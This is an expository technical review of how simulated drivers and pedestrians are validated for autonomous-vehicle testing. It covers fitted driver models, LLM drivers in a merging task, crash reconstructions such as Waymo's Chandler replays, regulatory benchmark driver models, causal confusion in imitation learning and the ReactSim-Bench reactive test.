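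They tried this on a driver model from earlier research on self-driving control. The model assumes that a driver chooses actions to maximise a reward:

$$R=\theta_{\text{speed}}\phi_{\text{speed}}+\theta_{\text{lane}}\phi_{\text{lane}}+\theta_{\text{edge}}\phi_{\text{edge}}+\theta_{\text{near}}\phi_{\text{near}}$$

The $\phi$ terms are fixed formulas for the car's deviation from its desired speed and its closeness to the lane centre, the road edge and other vehicles. The weights $\theta$ represent how much each of these matters to a particular driver. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates the weights from what the driver did.

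Siebinga and colleagues extracted 5,581 lane changes to the left from drone recordings of German motorways and fitted the model to each one separately. The fitting failed for 2,302, usually because the procedure moved toward rewarding drivers for departing from their desired speed. The researchers put each of the remaining 3,279 fitted models back into the scene it came from and supplied it with the complete future movements of the surrounding vehicles.

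Every human driver had changed lanes without crashing. The model changed lanes in 40.2% of cases and stayed behind the car ahead in 18.1%, as another driver might have done. It failed badly in the other 41.7%, colliding in 26.7% of cases and leaving the road in 15.0%. When the cases in which fitting failed are included, the model reproduced only 24% of the original lane changes.

When the model did change lanes, it waited too long. The average of 1/TTC at the moment of crossing the lane marking was 0.47 per second for the model and 0.19 for people, which correspond to about 2.1 and 5.3 seconds from hitting the car ahead. The time gap, which is the distance to that car divided by the driver's speed, averaged 0.85 seconds for the model and 1.05 seconds for people.

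A model can fit a driver's actions and still crash, because fitting only finds the weights that best explain those actions under the chosen formulas, without having the model drive. Suppose a driver is 40 m behind a lorry and closing at 10 m/s, so she would hit it in four seconds. She moves into the left lane, 15 m behind a car travelling at her own speed, and is now much safer. But the model's formula for nearby vehicles uses only distance, so it rates the left lane as more dangerous. Fitting then explains her move by giving closeness a very low weight, as if she hardly minded being near other vehicles.

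When the fitted model drives, moving left still carries a small penalty, so it stays in the right lane. As it approaches the lorry, the low weight makes the penalty for hitting the lorry smaller than the penalty for slowing down, and the model crashes. Siebinga and colleagues inspected a random selection of runs and traced many of the crashes to this mechanism. They suggest replacing distance with a measure based on time to collision (TTC).

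The model also planned only a fifth of a second ahead, in which a car at the average recorded speed covers about 6 m. This was too short to account for the benefit of joining a slow left lane to overtake a lorry further on. A longer horizon might have prevented some of the failures, so the 41.7% applies to this version of the model rather than to inverse reinforcement learning in general.

### Language models in a merging task

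Researchers have since applied the same kind of test to newer agents. *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior* (Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov, 2026) tested two large language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, as drivers in a simplified merging task. Two cars approach a merge point where neither has right of way, and the drivers control only their speed. Pairs of people had already done the task in a driving simulator. In the new runs, a separate copy of the language model controlled each car. Once a second, each copy received the speeds and distances as text and replied with a plan for accelerating or braking.

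Mohammad and colleagues estimated how projected headway and relative speed at the start affected who went first. Projected headway is how far ahead a car would be at the merge point if neither driver changed speed. A positive number in the first two rows means that an advantage made a driver more likely to go first.

| | People | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of projected headway | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0.50 |
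| Effect of relative speed | −3.30 | −0.57 | 2.12 |
| Average gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Trials with a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |

Both models reproduced the direction of the headway effect, but neither reproduced the speed effect. At the same projected headway, the faster car starts further from the merge point, and people in that car were less likely to go first. For o3, the speed effect was not significant, but a small sample alone doesn't explain the mismatch, because the 95% confidence interval (about −1.6 to 0.4) is far from the human value. For Gemini, the effect was in the wrong direction.

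Gemini's average gap was within a centimetre of the human average, but it crashed nine times as often as people did. Its average includes only the 82 of its 110 trials that ended without a collision. A tester who looked only at safety margins would have rated it highly, which is a good reason to check first how many trials ended in a collision.

The results also depended on the prompt. When Mohammad and colleagues removed the instruction to decide whether to merge first or yield before planning the acceleration, o3 showed the human speed effect. Removing the instruction to drive like a human reduced Gemini's collision rate to 14.55%. Choosing the prompt that produces the most human-like driving would therefore be calibration.

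A purpose-built model came closer to human behaviour in a similar task. *A merging interaction model explains human drivers' behaviour* (2023) reports that the model reproduced the direction of both effects, although the speed effect was weaker than in people. The model's average gap was 4.8 m, compared with 4.5 m for human drivers, but its gaps correlated only loosely with those of individual pairs of drivers.

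### Pedestrians at crossings

Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, tested a simulated pedestrian for ten patterns from earlier research. The pedestrian learned in the CARLA driving simulator by trial and error, not by imitating recorded people, and had noisy vision and delayed movements. It was more likely to accept longer gaps in traffic, and more likely to accept a gap of a given length after waiting. In dense traffic, it hesitated and turned back more often.

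For most patterns, the model passed if the trend went in the right direction. This standard is lenient, because a simulated pedestrian could accept far too many short gaps and still pass by accepting long ones more often. A vehicle hit the new model's pedestrian in 7.5% of 10,000 crossings, compared with 23.3% for CARLA's standard pedestrian. On a map the new model had not trained on, the rate was 9.5%. Wang and colleagues had set vehicles not to yield to pedestrians, which makes crossing harder than on most real streets, but the model's collision rate is still much too high for estimating how often driving software would hit someone.

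Any sensible agent would show some of these patterns. A simulated pedestrian that loses points for being hit will hesitate more in heavy traffic, whether or not it decides as people do. Human quirks are better evidence that it does. For example, people often accept a shorter time gap when the approaching car is faster, and therefore further away at a given time gap, and the simulated pedestrian did too.

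Even then, the pattern might come partly from a training rule rather than from the human-like limits on vision. The training penalised the pedestrian whenever a vehicle came within 3 m. A car at 20 km/h is 2.8 m away half a second before it arrives, while one at 50 km/h is 6.9 m away, so a narrow escape from the slower car is more likely to incur the penalty. Wang and colleagues have yet to test the effect of each component separately.

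*Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* compares simulated pedestrians and drivers with recordings from a real zebra crossing. A model trained to imitate the recordings matched the pooled distances between pedestrian and car fairly well, with a KS statistic of 0.12, but its drivers didn't slow down on the approach as real drivers did. Agents that learned by trial and error without human limits on vision or movement also failed to reproduce real behaviour, because the pedestrians always crossed first and the drivers never yielded to them. With both kinds of limit added, drivers did yield, but the model usually let the pedestrian go first in cases where the real driver had gone first. Its settings were also tuned on the same recordings, which partly explains its agreement with them.

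Example rollouts show which outcomes a model can produce, but not how often it produces them. Pei and colleagues show three rollouts of SMART-R1 at an intersection. In one, both drivers wait; in another, the left-turning driver yields; and in the third, the oncoming driver yields. Testing whether the model does this realistically would require counting how often each outcome occurs at different gaps and comparing the rates with recorded traffic.

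### Who chooses the patterns?

The main objection to these tests is that the analyst chooses what to look for. A model can pass every test and still fail at something nobody tested. The choice can also favour a particular model. Wang and colleagues report that their pedestrian model reproduces all ten patterns and that no earlier model reproduces more than four, but they selected the ten themselves. The analyst also chooses thresholds, such as one second for a conflict or 0.3 m for an unsafe gap.

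Choosing the patterns, thresholds and acceptable errors before running the model would reduce this problem, especially if someone other than the developer chose them, but it would not make the list of patterns complete. WOSAC has the same limitation because its organisers chose which features to score.

Testers can check for a known pattern of human driving even in a scene with no recorded traffic. If a developer wants to try driving software at a junction that hasn't been built yet, a tester can simulate the junction, send cars through at chosen gaps and speeds, and compare the agents' decisions with a gap-acceptance curve from similar junctions. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) takes a similar approach to whole streams of traffic, placing drivers controlled by language models in the setup of a 2008 experiment known for its stop-and-go waves.

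A controlled experiment can also give stronger evidence of human behaviour than recorded traffic. Wang and colleagues compared their simulated pedestrian with people in an experiment in which a car approached at a set speed and stopped either 4 m or 8 m away. Because the experimenters decided how the car braked, no traffic light or other hidden cause could explain both the braking and the pedestrians' response, so the experiment gives direct evidence of how the braking affected people. Both the people and the simulated pedestrian started to cross earlier when the car approached more slowly or stopped further away, although the exact times differed.

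People in driving experiments may take risks they would avoid on a real road. The human pairs in the merging task collided in 2.83% of trials, far more often than drivers do on real motorways. A missing pattern also counts against an agent only if human drivers show that pattern in the scene being simulated. In the NGSIM data, the evidence for courtesy lane changes came from only one of the two motorways, US 101, so a tester simulating a different motorway would not know whether to expect them.

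## Reconstruction of single recorded events

A crash reconstruction covers a single event, whereas a gap-acceptance curve describes many people. Investigators use the evidence to work out how each road user moved, and can then rerun the event in a simulator.

In a factual replay, a simulated agent starts from the recorded scene and nothing else changes. The tester compares the agent's path, or the moment it brakes, with what the real driver did. In a counterfactual replay, the tester changes one participant or one action, such as by replacing a speeding driver with driving software, and observes how the event ends. The result can't test the simulator's models, because it is a prediction that depends on all of them and there is no recording of that ending to compare it with.

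Even when a simulation replays the conditions of a recorded crash unchanged, the simulated driver is hard to score, because the record holds only one outcome. If 2% of drivers would have crashed in that situation, an agent that matched human drivers perfectly would avoid the crash in about 98 of 100 rollouts. A tester who required a crash would score it below an agent that always crashes.

Reaction times from many people in the same emergency are more informative than a single recorded event. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) compares a driver model with the participants in an experiment. The model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants', but they varied less. In one scenario, about a tenth of the participants crashed without any noticeable reaction, perhaps because they were distracted, and the model doesn't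 include distraction. A model whose reaction times have the right median but vary too little will miss many of the slow reactions that cause crashes.

### How investigators reconstruct a crash

A car that brakes at a constant rate $a$ and skids for a distance $s$ before stopping was travelling at $v=\sqrt{2as}$. The investigator can measure the skid mark but usually has to assume the braking rate. *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding* (Davis, 2001) allows for rates from 0.45 times gravity on polished asphalt to 1.0 times gravity on new concrete. For a 20-metre mark, the lower rate gives 48 km/h and the higher rate gives 71 km/h. On a road with a 60 km/h limit, the mark alone can't show whether the driver was speeding.

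Video narrows the range of possible speeds in a reconstruction. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) used 143 Chinese crashes filmed by street or in-vehicle cameras. A car's speed is the distance between two reference points divided by the time the car takes to cover it, which comes from counting frames. If the points are 6 m apart and the car needs ten frames at 25 frames per second, its speed is 15 m/s. Miscounting by one frame changes the result to 13.6 or 16.7 m/s.

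In-car recorders also help, but their data can be incomplete or wrong. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) used near-crashes from SHRP2, a US study that fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and radar. Because the radar data had gaps and sometimes mixed up vehicles, the researchers marked the other car's position in the video by hand and used the radar only to correct the distances.

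When there is no recording, investigators rely on police reports, witness statements and sketches. *CrashAgent* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to turn written reports and diagrams into simulated crashes. Its evaluation on US crash reports compares the simulated crashes with the original diagrams. A match shows that the right vehicles met in the right place, but a diagram contains little information about how fast they were going or when anyone braked.

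Reaction times are especially uncertain because the investigator also has to know when the driver could first have seen the danger. In *Indirect Clinical Evidence of Driver Inattention as a Cause of Crashes*, Davis estimated them for several real crashes. For a driver filmed running into the car ahead on a motorway, the estimate was 1.65 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.15. For a driver who hit a five-year-old boy, Davis used a scale drawing, a skid mark and how far the child was thrown to estimate 2.4 seconds, with a 95% range from 0.8 to 4.6, which includes reaction times for both an alert driver and a badly distracted one.

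### Inferring the driver from the crash

In causal theory, an analyst answers a counterfactual question in three steps. The analyst infers the hidden traits of the people and the scene from what happened, changes the action in question, and predicts the outcome while holding the inferred traits fixed.

Suppose a driver travelling at 20 m/s sees an obstacle 50 m ahead, brakes at 8 m/s² and still hits it. Would she have hit it at 15 m/s? With speed $v$, braking rate $a$ and reaction time $r$, a driver stops in time if

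$$vr+\frac{v^2}{2a}\le 50,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r\le\frac{50}{v}-\frac{v}{2a}.$$

She could have avoided the crash with a reaction time of up to 1.25 seconds at 20 m/s, or 2.40 seconds at 15 m/s. Since she crashed at 20 m/s, her reaction time must have been longer than 1.25 seconds.

Now suppose 80% of people react within 1.25 seconds, 15% take between 1.25 and 2.40 seconds, and 5% take longer. A simulator that samples a new driver at 15 m/s will avoid the crash in 95% of runs. But the driver who crashed belongs to the slowest 20%, so her chance of avoiding it is

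$$P(r\le 2.40\mid r>1.25)=\frac{0.15}{0.20}=75\%.$$

The 95% figure is suitable for predicting how future drivers will cope with such an obstacle at 15 m/s, but not for judging whether the lower speed would have prevented this crash.

More evidence can settle the question. If the damage shows that she hit the obstacle at 10 m/s, she had braked for 18.75 m, which leaves 31.25 m for her reaction, or 1.56 seconds. With that reaction time, she would have stopped in time from 15 m/s. If she hit it at the full 20 m/s, she hadn't braked, so her reaction time was at least 2.5 seconds and she would have crashed at 15 m/s as well. The 75% therefore reflects missing information about her. The University of Minnesota's *A Case Controlled Study of Driving Speed and Crash Risk* likewise distinguishes reconstruction, which treats a crash as essentially deterministic, from statistical studies, which treat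 it as random.

The calculation also assumes that she would have reacted equally fast at both speeds. Drivers tend to react faster when a danger is more urgent, so she might have reacted more slowly at 15 m/s, and 75% may be too high.

Davis applied the three steps to eight collisions between cars and pedestrians on roads with a 60 km/h limit. He started with plausible ranges for reaction time, braking rate and the other unknowns, and narrowed them using the skid marks, the throw distance and the severity of the injuries. He then set the speed to 60 km/h and computed the probability that the car would have stopped in time. The probabilities ranged from 3% to 76% and added up to an expected 3.8 prevented collisions.

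Two simpler calculations used a single typical value for each unknown, so every collision came out as either prevented or not. The first gave three prevented collisions and the second gave one. In one case, the car stopped in time in the first calculation and hit the pedestrian at 8 km/h in the second, while Davis put the probability of prevention at 65%.

Learned simulators usually skip the inference step. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two models that generate the video a car's camera would record if the car took a given path. In some test cases, a vehicle emerges from a side street just after the model's input ends. If a tester asks what the camera would have shown had the car accelerated, the generated video should include that vehicle, but nothing in the input shows that it is coming.

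Zhang, Cui and colleagues scripted 186 cases in the CARLA simulator so they could rerun each one with the changed action. They scored the predictions from 0, for a scene in which the event never happens, to 1, for the true alternative. On one of two similarity measures, the models scored 0.38 and 0.31, and these scores rose to 0.70 and 0.67 when the models were also given the rest of the original recording. Nearly all of the gain came from moving recorded pixels into the new viewpoint.

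This is good evidence that a prediction from the history alone doesn't reconstruct a particular event. The other vehicles followed fixed scripts, so the result provides no evidence about how people would have responded to the changed action. The prediction covers only one second, partly because drivers need about that long to react.

### The Chandler fatal crashes

Waymo has used counterfactual replay to test its own driving software. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, studied fatal crashes among human road users in Chandler, Arizona, where the company runs robotaxis. They found 107 from 2008 to 2017 and obtained usable records for 91 of them. The software could replace only drivers of cars or other light vehicles, on mapped roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph, which left 72 crashes and 91 roles to simulate. An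 outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results or why.

The researchers called the person whose unexpected move led to the crash the initiator, and the person who had to react the responder. For example, when a driver turns left across oncoming traffic, that driver is usually the initiator and the oncoming driver is the responder. The software replaced one person at a time.

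Putting the software in the human driver's place could make the conflict disappear. If the human was speeding towards a junction, a car at the legal speed would arrive after the other vehicle had gone. The researchers worked out where the two vehicles would have met if neither had reacted, then timed the software's approach so that, at its normal speed, it would get there at the same moment as the other vehicle. The software started far enough back for the other vehicle to be out of sensor range, and drove freely from there. For drivers who had run a red light, the researchers set the timing with an artificial green light, then ran the test with the real red.

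| Role the software took | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle hit the software's car from behind. In the four less severe cases, another vehicle turned left across its path, and the software reduced its own impact speed by 19% to 66%. It avoided 20 of the 32 responder crashes without urgent braking or steering.

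The perfect result for initiators is not very surprising, because these drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without enough room, all of which Waymo designed its software to avoid. The simulations are fair evidence that the software wouldn't repeat these mistakes, but, as Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge, they provide no information about mistakes that only software makes.

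They also acknowledge that they used one reconstruction per crash, mostly based on police material that leaves out the surrounding traffic. They systematically varied only the timing of some traffic lights. They ran each simulation five times and reported the worst outcome, but the results hardly differed because the only other variation came from randomness in the software and the simulator. The repeats therefore can't show what would have happened if, for example, the other car had been going 5 mph faster than the investigators thought. Some crashes were only narrowly avoided, so a different but equally plausible reconstruction might have ended in a collision.

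### What the other driver would have done

The Chandler study tests the driving software but assumes that the other road user follows a fixed path without braking or swerving, even if the real person did either. Scanlon and colleagues consider this assumption conservative because people often try to avoid an imminent crash. That argument is reasonable once a conflict has begun, but it doesn't cover the decision that started it.

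Suppose a driver turned left in front of a speeding car that was doing 25 m/s and was 50 m, or two seconds, from the junction. A car obeying the limit at 20 m/s would have to be only 40 m away when the turn began to arrive at the same moment, and a driver who judges gaps by distance might have waited for it. The researchers concede that some turns may have depended on the responding driver's speeding. Their replays show how the software handles a conflict much like the recorded one, but they don't quite show whether this crash would have happened.

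The study does not test simulated road users, because the road users around the software are recordings or extrapolations. Benchmarks such as ReactSim-Bench test the surrounding agents instead.

### An attentive human as the benchmark

Drivers in fatal crashes are often drunk, tired or distracted, so outperforming them is a low standard. A follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, compared the software with a model of a human driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". A statistical model fitted to recordings of real driving sets NIEON's response time based on how quickly evidence of the danger builds up. NIEON then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s² and can also swerve.

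The comparison covers the 16 responder cases in which the software had needed to act urgently. The software prevented 12 of these crashes and NIEON prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by an estimated 93%, and NIEON reduced it by 84%.

NIEON failed to prevent six crashes, including all four that the software failed to prevent, so their results differ in only two cases. If neither were better, both cases would still favour the same one half the time by chance. The injury estimates are stronger evidence, because the software had the lower injury risk in all six cases.

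NIEON replaces Waymo's software at the start of the conflict and starts with the same speed and position. In one case, this made the outcome slightly worse than in the original crash, because the human driver had been going a little slower than the software. The comparison therefore measures only the emergency reaction, not how many crashes attentive people would have avoided by driving their own way.

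NIEON also uses a single response time for each scenario. In the example of the obstacle 50 m ahead, a fifth of the people crash, but a model travelling at 20 m/s never crashes with a fixed response time of 1.2 seconds and always crashes with one of 1.3 seconds.

Approach speed became an issue after a real collision in January 2026. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account by US transport safety investigators, reports that a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing the street in a school zone in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo's *a commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the child came out from behind a tall SUV, and the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company said its model estimated that a fully attentive human "in this same situation" would have hit the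 child at about 14 mph.

If the Waymo car and the attentive human both brake at a constant 8 m/s², the difference between impact at 6 mph and at 14 mph comes from starting to brake about a quarter of a second earlier. Approach speed matters more, since on the same assumption the human would have stopped short of the child from 12 mph if the child had appeared at the same distance. Waymo's figure may well be right for a human approaching at 17 mph, but it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going that fast. McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026) mentions a crossing guard and several double-parked cars nearby, and quotes federal regulators who expect to examine how the software is meant to behave around schools.

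### When the driver model decides the result

Bärgman, Boda and Dozza (2017), in *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes*, measured how much the choice of driver model matters. They simulated 34 recorded rear-end crashes with two safety systems, one that warns the driver of an impending collision and one that brakes automatically. For the warning system, the share of crashes avoided differed greatly between driver models built on different ideas, but only slightly between similar ones. For automatic braking, the choice of model made little difference.

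A warning works only through the driver's response, so testers can check a result by swapping in a driver model built on different principles. If the result changes, it depends on assumptions about people that need separate evidence. Agreement between two similar models is much less reassuring than agreement between dissimilar ones, since similar models may share the same error.

UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver as guides to which crashes a human could have prevented. Olleja and colleagues tested both on 38 near-crashes in which another car had cut in. They removed the human driver's braking, kept the car at a constant speed from the point where that braking had begun, and used each model to determine when to brake. The other car always followed its recorded path.

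This design combines factual and counterfactual replay. The simulation matches the recording up to the point where the human driver braked, so comparing when the model and the driver brake is a factual check. If the model brakes later, whether it then crashes is a counterfactual question.

One model, CCDM, starts to react when the other car strays more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. It waits 1.15 seconds and then brakes if the time to collision is below two seconds. It braked in 34 of the 38 events. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of those, and its median delay relative to the driver across all 34 was 0.5 seconds. The model crashed in three of the 24 events that would have ended in a crash without any reaction.

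All three crashes involved a car that moved sideways quickly. Suppose a car is 0.475 m from the lane marking when CCDM starts to react. If it drifts at 0.5 m/s, it will be 0.1 m over the marking 1.15 seconds later. At 1.5 m/s, it will be 1.25 m over. A human driver can see that the faster drift is more urgent, but the model waits equally long in both cases.

The other model, FSM, brakes in proportion to a predicted risk of collision. It never crashed, so a test that counted only crashes would have given it a perfect score. But it braked before the human driver in 28 of the 38 events, and by more than two seconds in five of them. In one event it reacted to a car two lanes away.

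If the benchmark brakes too late, a regulator deciding on approval may excuse crashes that people would have avoided. If it brakes at every small movement, it may already be out of danger when a vehicle cuts in too suddenly for any human to avoid a crash, and the regulator may then blame an automated car for crashing.

The crash counts could overstate how much a model differs from human drivers, because the sample included only drivers who had avoided a crash. Even a perfect model of human variation would occasionally crash where the recorded driver didn't. But this selection probably doesn't explain CCDM's three crashes, since only three of the 685 events in the original pool were crashes. The late braking is stronger evidence than the crashes because it appears in most of the events.

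### What hand-picked cases can show

One reliable reconstruction is enough to show that something can happen. CCDM's three crashes show that a model in a safety regulation can hit a car that a real driver avoided, at least if the other car behaves as recorded. Averages over ordinary driving would have shown this less clearly.

A single case can also show how a crash comes about. In one of the motorway crashes that Davis reconstructed from video, seven cars braked one after another, and the seventh hit the sixth. The seventh driver's reaction time was unremarkable, but the third had taken 4.2 seconds to brake after the car ahead did. When Davis reduced this to two seconds in the reconstruction and left everything else unchanged, the seventh driver needed to brake at only 3.7 m/s² to stop in time. That driver had braked at 6.2 m/s² in the real crash, so a faster reaction by the third driver,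 who wasn't involved in the collision, would probably have prevented it. Drivers who react later than their time gap to the car ahead tend to have to brake harder than that car, until someone further back can't brake hard enough. A tester could check whether simulated drivers produce the same pattern.

The share of the 38 cut-ins in which a model crashes is not an estimate of its crash rate on the road, because that share depends on how the events were chosen. An earlier team and then Olleja and colleagues narrowed the 685 events to these 38. The earlier team reviewed only 209, then dropped those in which the driver steered instead of braking or was listed in the database as distracted, and those that didn't look dangerous enough. Two thirds of the remaining drivers were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed drivers in the US. Olleja and colleagues believe that the sample leans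 towards average or less careful drivers, but they can't be certain.

Selecting only crashes creates a larger problem. Suppose human drivers face 1,000 conflicts and crash in ten. In the same conflicts, driving software would avoid eight of those crashes but would crash in five of the 990 conflicts that people resolved safely. Replaying the ten crashes would suggest that the software prevents 80% of them, but the total would fall only from ten to seven, a reduction of 30%. The replays would miss the five new crashes because investigators don't reconstruct conflicts that ended safely.

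Restricting the sample to fatal crashes distorts it further. *Causal inference to formalize responsibility analyses in road safety epidemiology* examines the bias from having data only on severe crashes, and notes that speed directly affects severity. Fatal crashes therefore involve a larger share of speeding drivers than conflicts in general, which favours software that keeps to the speed limit. The 82% from Chandler is based on 39 roles in fatal crashes in that one city. An estimate for all driving would also need data on the conflicts that people survived or avoided, or a generated crash population that represents them in the right proportions.

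## Tests that change what another vehicle does

Developers can take a recorded scene, send one vehicle along a new path and watch how the simulated drivers around it respond. This test is closer to the intended use of simulated traffic than any comparison with an unaltered log. But nobody knows how the real drivers would have responded to the new path, so testers need another standard for judging the simulated drivers' response.

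### How a model can fit every log and react wrongly

Suppose two cars, A and B, reach a merge at the same moment in many recordings. In half of them A goes first and B slows down, in the other half B goes first and A slows down, and they never collide. Perhaps A's driver does as he likes and B's driver adapts. Or perhaps B's driver does as she likes and A's driver adapts. With $a$ and $b$ for the two drivers' actions, these explanations correspond to two ways of splitting the same joint probability:

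$$p(a,b)=p(a)\,p(b\mid a)=p(b)\,p(a\mid b)$$

Both explanations fit the recordings perfectly. Suppose driving software takes over A and always goes first. If B's driver adapts to A, B slows down every time, but if she chooses regardless of what A does, B also goes in half of the runs and the cars crash. A model that has learned the wrong explanation can therefore be badly wrong about the crash rate, even though it matches every recording. The error doesn't show when the model drives both cars, because it then picks compatible actions for them.

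Asking the model what B will do for a given action by A doesn't reveal the error either. In *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction*, Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues (2021) built a model to answer questions like "If I take action X, what will agent B do?" and measured interaction by how much the prediction for B changed. At the merge, knowing A's action completely changes the prediction for B under both explanations, so a large change shows that the two motions are related but not who yields to whom.

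The order of events helps somewhat in working out which driver responded to the other, since a driver can't respond to something that hasn't happened yet. But drivers anticipate one another, and both may be responding to something missing from the log, such as a turn signal.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) identified the general problem, which it also calls causal misidentification. A model trained to imitate an expert is given everything the expert saw, but not which parts of it caused the expert's actions. For example, if a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, a model whose input includes the dashboard may learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the pedestrian in the road. It predicts the recorded driver's actions very well, but when it drives by itself, the light never comes on, so it doesn't brake.

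De Haan and colleagues' remedy, as *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) summarises it, is to train policies based on different guesses about which inputs matter, then try them out to find the right guess. They tested this only in fairly simple synthetic settings. For simulated traffic, trying out the policies would mean driving among real people. Testing them among other learned agents would be circular, because those agents may also rely on the wrong inputs.

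A common special case is a model that repeats its own last action. Suppose a driver brakes once for two seconds during an eight-second scene with ten steps a second. The action changes at only two of the 80 steps, so a model that copies the previous action is right 97.5% of the time without using any information about other vehicles. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a remedy that needs no trials in the environment, because the designer knows in advance that the previous action is the misleading input. At the merge, the input that may mislead the model is the other car's motion, which the designer can't simply suppress because drivers often do respond to it.

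Some researchers dispute this diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) cites work that attributes such failures to a model's own actions leading it into situations missing from its training data. It adds that each known case has so far needed its own fix or burdensome further questions to the expert. Rahmani and colleagues likewise find that the usual remedies in traffic simulation, such as altered training data and self-play, don't guarantee correct responses to interventions. Developers have to test those responses directly, whichever diagnosis is right.

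### Putting the test vehicle on a new path

ReactSim-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues released in June 2026, does this with scenes from the nuPlan dataset. Each scene has one second of history and eight seconds to simulate. The researchers selected scenes in which other vehicles were close enough to the recording vehicle to interact with it. They then had a learned planner propose 16 new paths for that vehicle in each scene. To make the paths more varied, they withheld the planner's navigation instructions and increased the randomness of its sampling.

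Rules removed paths that stayed too close to the log, left the road, required impossible movements, hardly affected anyone, or ran into stationary or slow vehicles. People then checked the remaining paths and kept at most one per scene. Any path they kept had to create a conflict that the surrounding drivers could reasonably avoid.

This produced 2,636 scenes in three classes. In 937, the test vehicle follows roughly its recorded route but speeds up, slows down or stops. In 900, it shifts sideways, for example by changing lanes or merging at a different place. In the other 799, it heads in a different direction, for example by taking another turn. Log replay leads to a collision in 83.46% of these scenes and brings the time to collision below half a second in 98.14%.

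Zhang and colleagues trained six models on nuPlan and tested each in two ways. In the reactive test, the test vehicle follows its new path and the model controls everyone else. In the joint test, the model also controls the test vehicle, as in WOSAC. The table gives the average number of vehicles per scene that are at fault in a collision with the test vehicle. The last column gives the average displacement error (ADE) in the joint test.

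| Model | Reactive test | Joint test | ADE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.9829 | – | – |
| CTG | 0.6195 | 0.2527 | 1.94 |
| VBD | 0.2276 | 0.0819 | 1.16 |
| MTR | 0.1457 | 0.0781 | 2.55 |
| CAT-K | 0.1426 | 0.0095 | 0.799 |
| SMART | 0.1419 | 0.0125 | 0.802 |
| TrajTok | 0.1407 | 0.0099 | 0.827 |

All six models collide less often than log replay, so they react to some extent. But SMART's collision count is 11 times as high in the reactive test as in the joint test, and CAT-K's is 15 times as high. In one scene, the test vehicle joins a main road from a ramp earlier than it did in the log. TrajTok's car brakes in time, CAT-K's brakes too little and hits the test vehicle, and CTG's drives almost as the recorded driver did.

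Zhang and colleagues conclude that more realistic models do not necessarily react better. One of their examples is CAT-K, a further-trained version of SMART, which scores higher than SMART on realism but slightly lower in the reactive test. The difference in the reactive test is about two collisions in 2,636 scenes, far too small to show that CAT-K reacts worse, but the extra training brought no visible improvement in reactions.

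The comparison of MTR with CTG is stronger. MTR was further from the log and scored lower on the likelihood of its motion, yet it had less than a quarter as many collisions in the reactive test, a difference of more than 1,200 collisions. However, MTR also had fewer collisions in the joint test, so a tester who used that count instead of ADE would have ranked the two models correctly.

### How often the model looks

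A model can plan several steps ahead and carry them out before planning again. Until it replans, it gets no new information about the test vehicle. If it plans every two seconds, a car it controls at 15 m/s can travel 30 m before responding to a vehicle that has just braked. At two plans a second, the rate used for the results in the table, the car travels at most 7.5 m.

Zhang and colleagues found that planning more than once a second generally reduced collisions in the reactive test, though the effect depended on the model. Very frequent planning can also let a model's own errors accumulate, as probably happened with Wayformer in WOSAC. In joint tests, this harm outweighs the benefit, because the model also controls the test vehicle and gains little from frequent updates on that vehicle's movements. Earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues found better realism in these tests with less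 than one plan every two seconds. A developer who chooses the planning rate by the WOSAC score may therefore choose one that is too slow for testing driving software that the model does not control.

Faster planning doesn't necessarily make an agent's reactions more human. People need time to notice a danger and move their foot to the brake. An agent that plans ten times a second and brakes at once could avoid crashes that even an attentive person wouldn't avoid.

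### Why the reactive test has more collisions

The joint and reactive tests differ in more than whether SMART controls every road user, so the rise from 0.0125 to 0.1419 doesn't isolate how much SMART depends on that control. In the reactive test, the test vehicle follows new paths that the researchers chose because they conflict with the recorded traffic. In the joint test, SMART drives the test vehicle itself and will mostly keep it out of such conflicts. People would probably also crash more often in the reactive test.

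The fixed path makes the test even harder, because the test vehicle never brakes or swerves, however close the others come. In a real conflict, both drivers usually adjust. Good driving software would also avoid some of these collisions.

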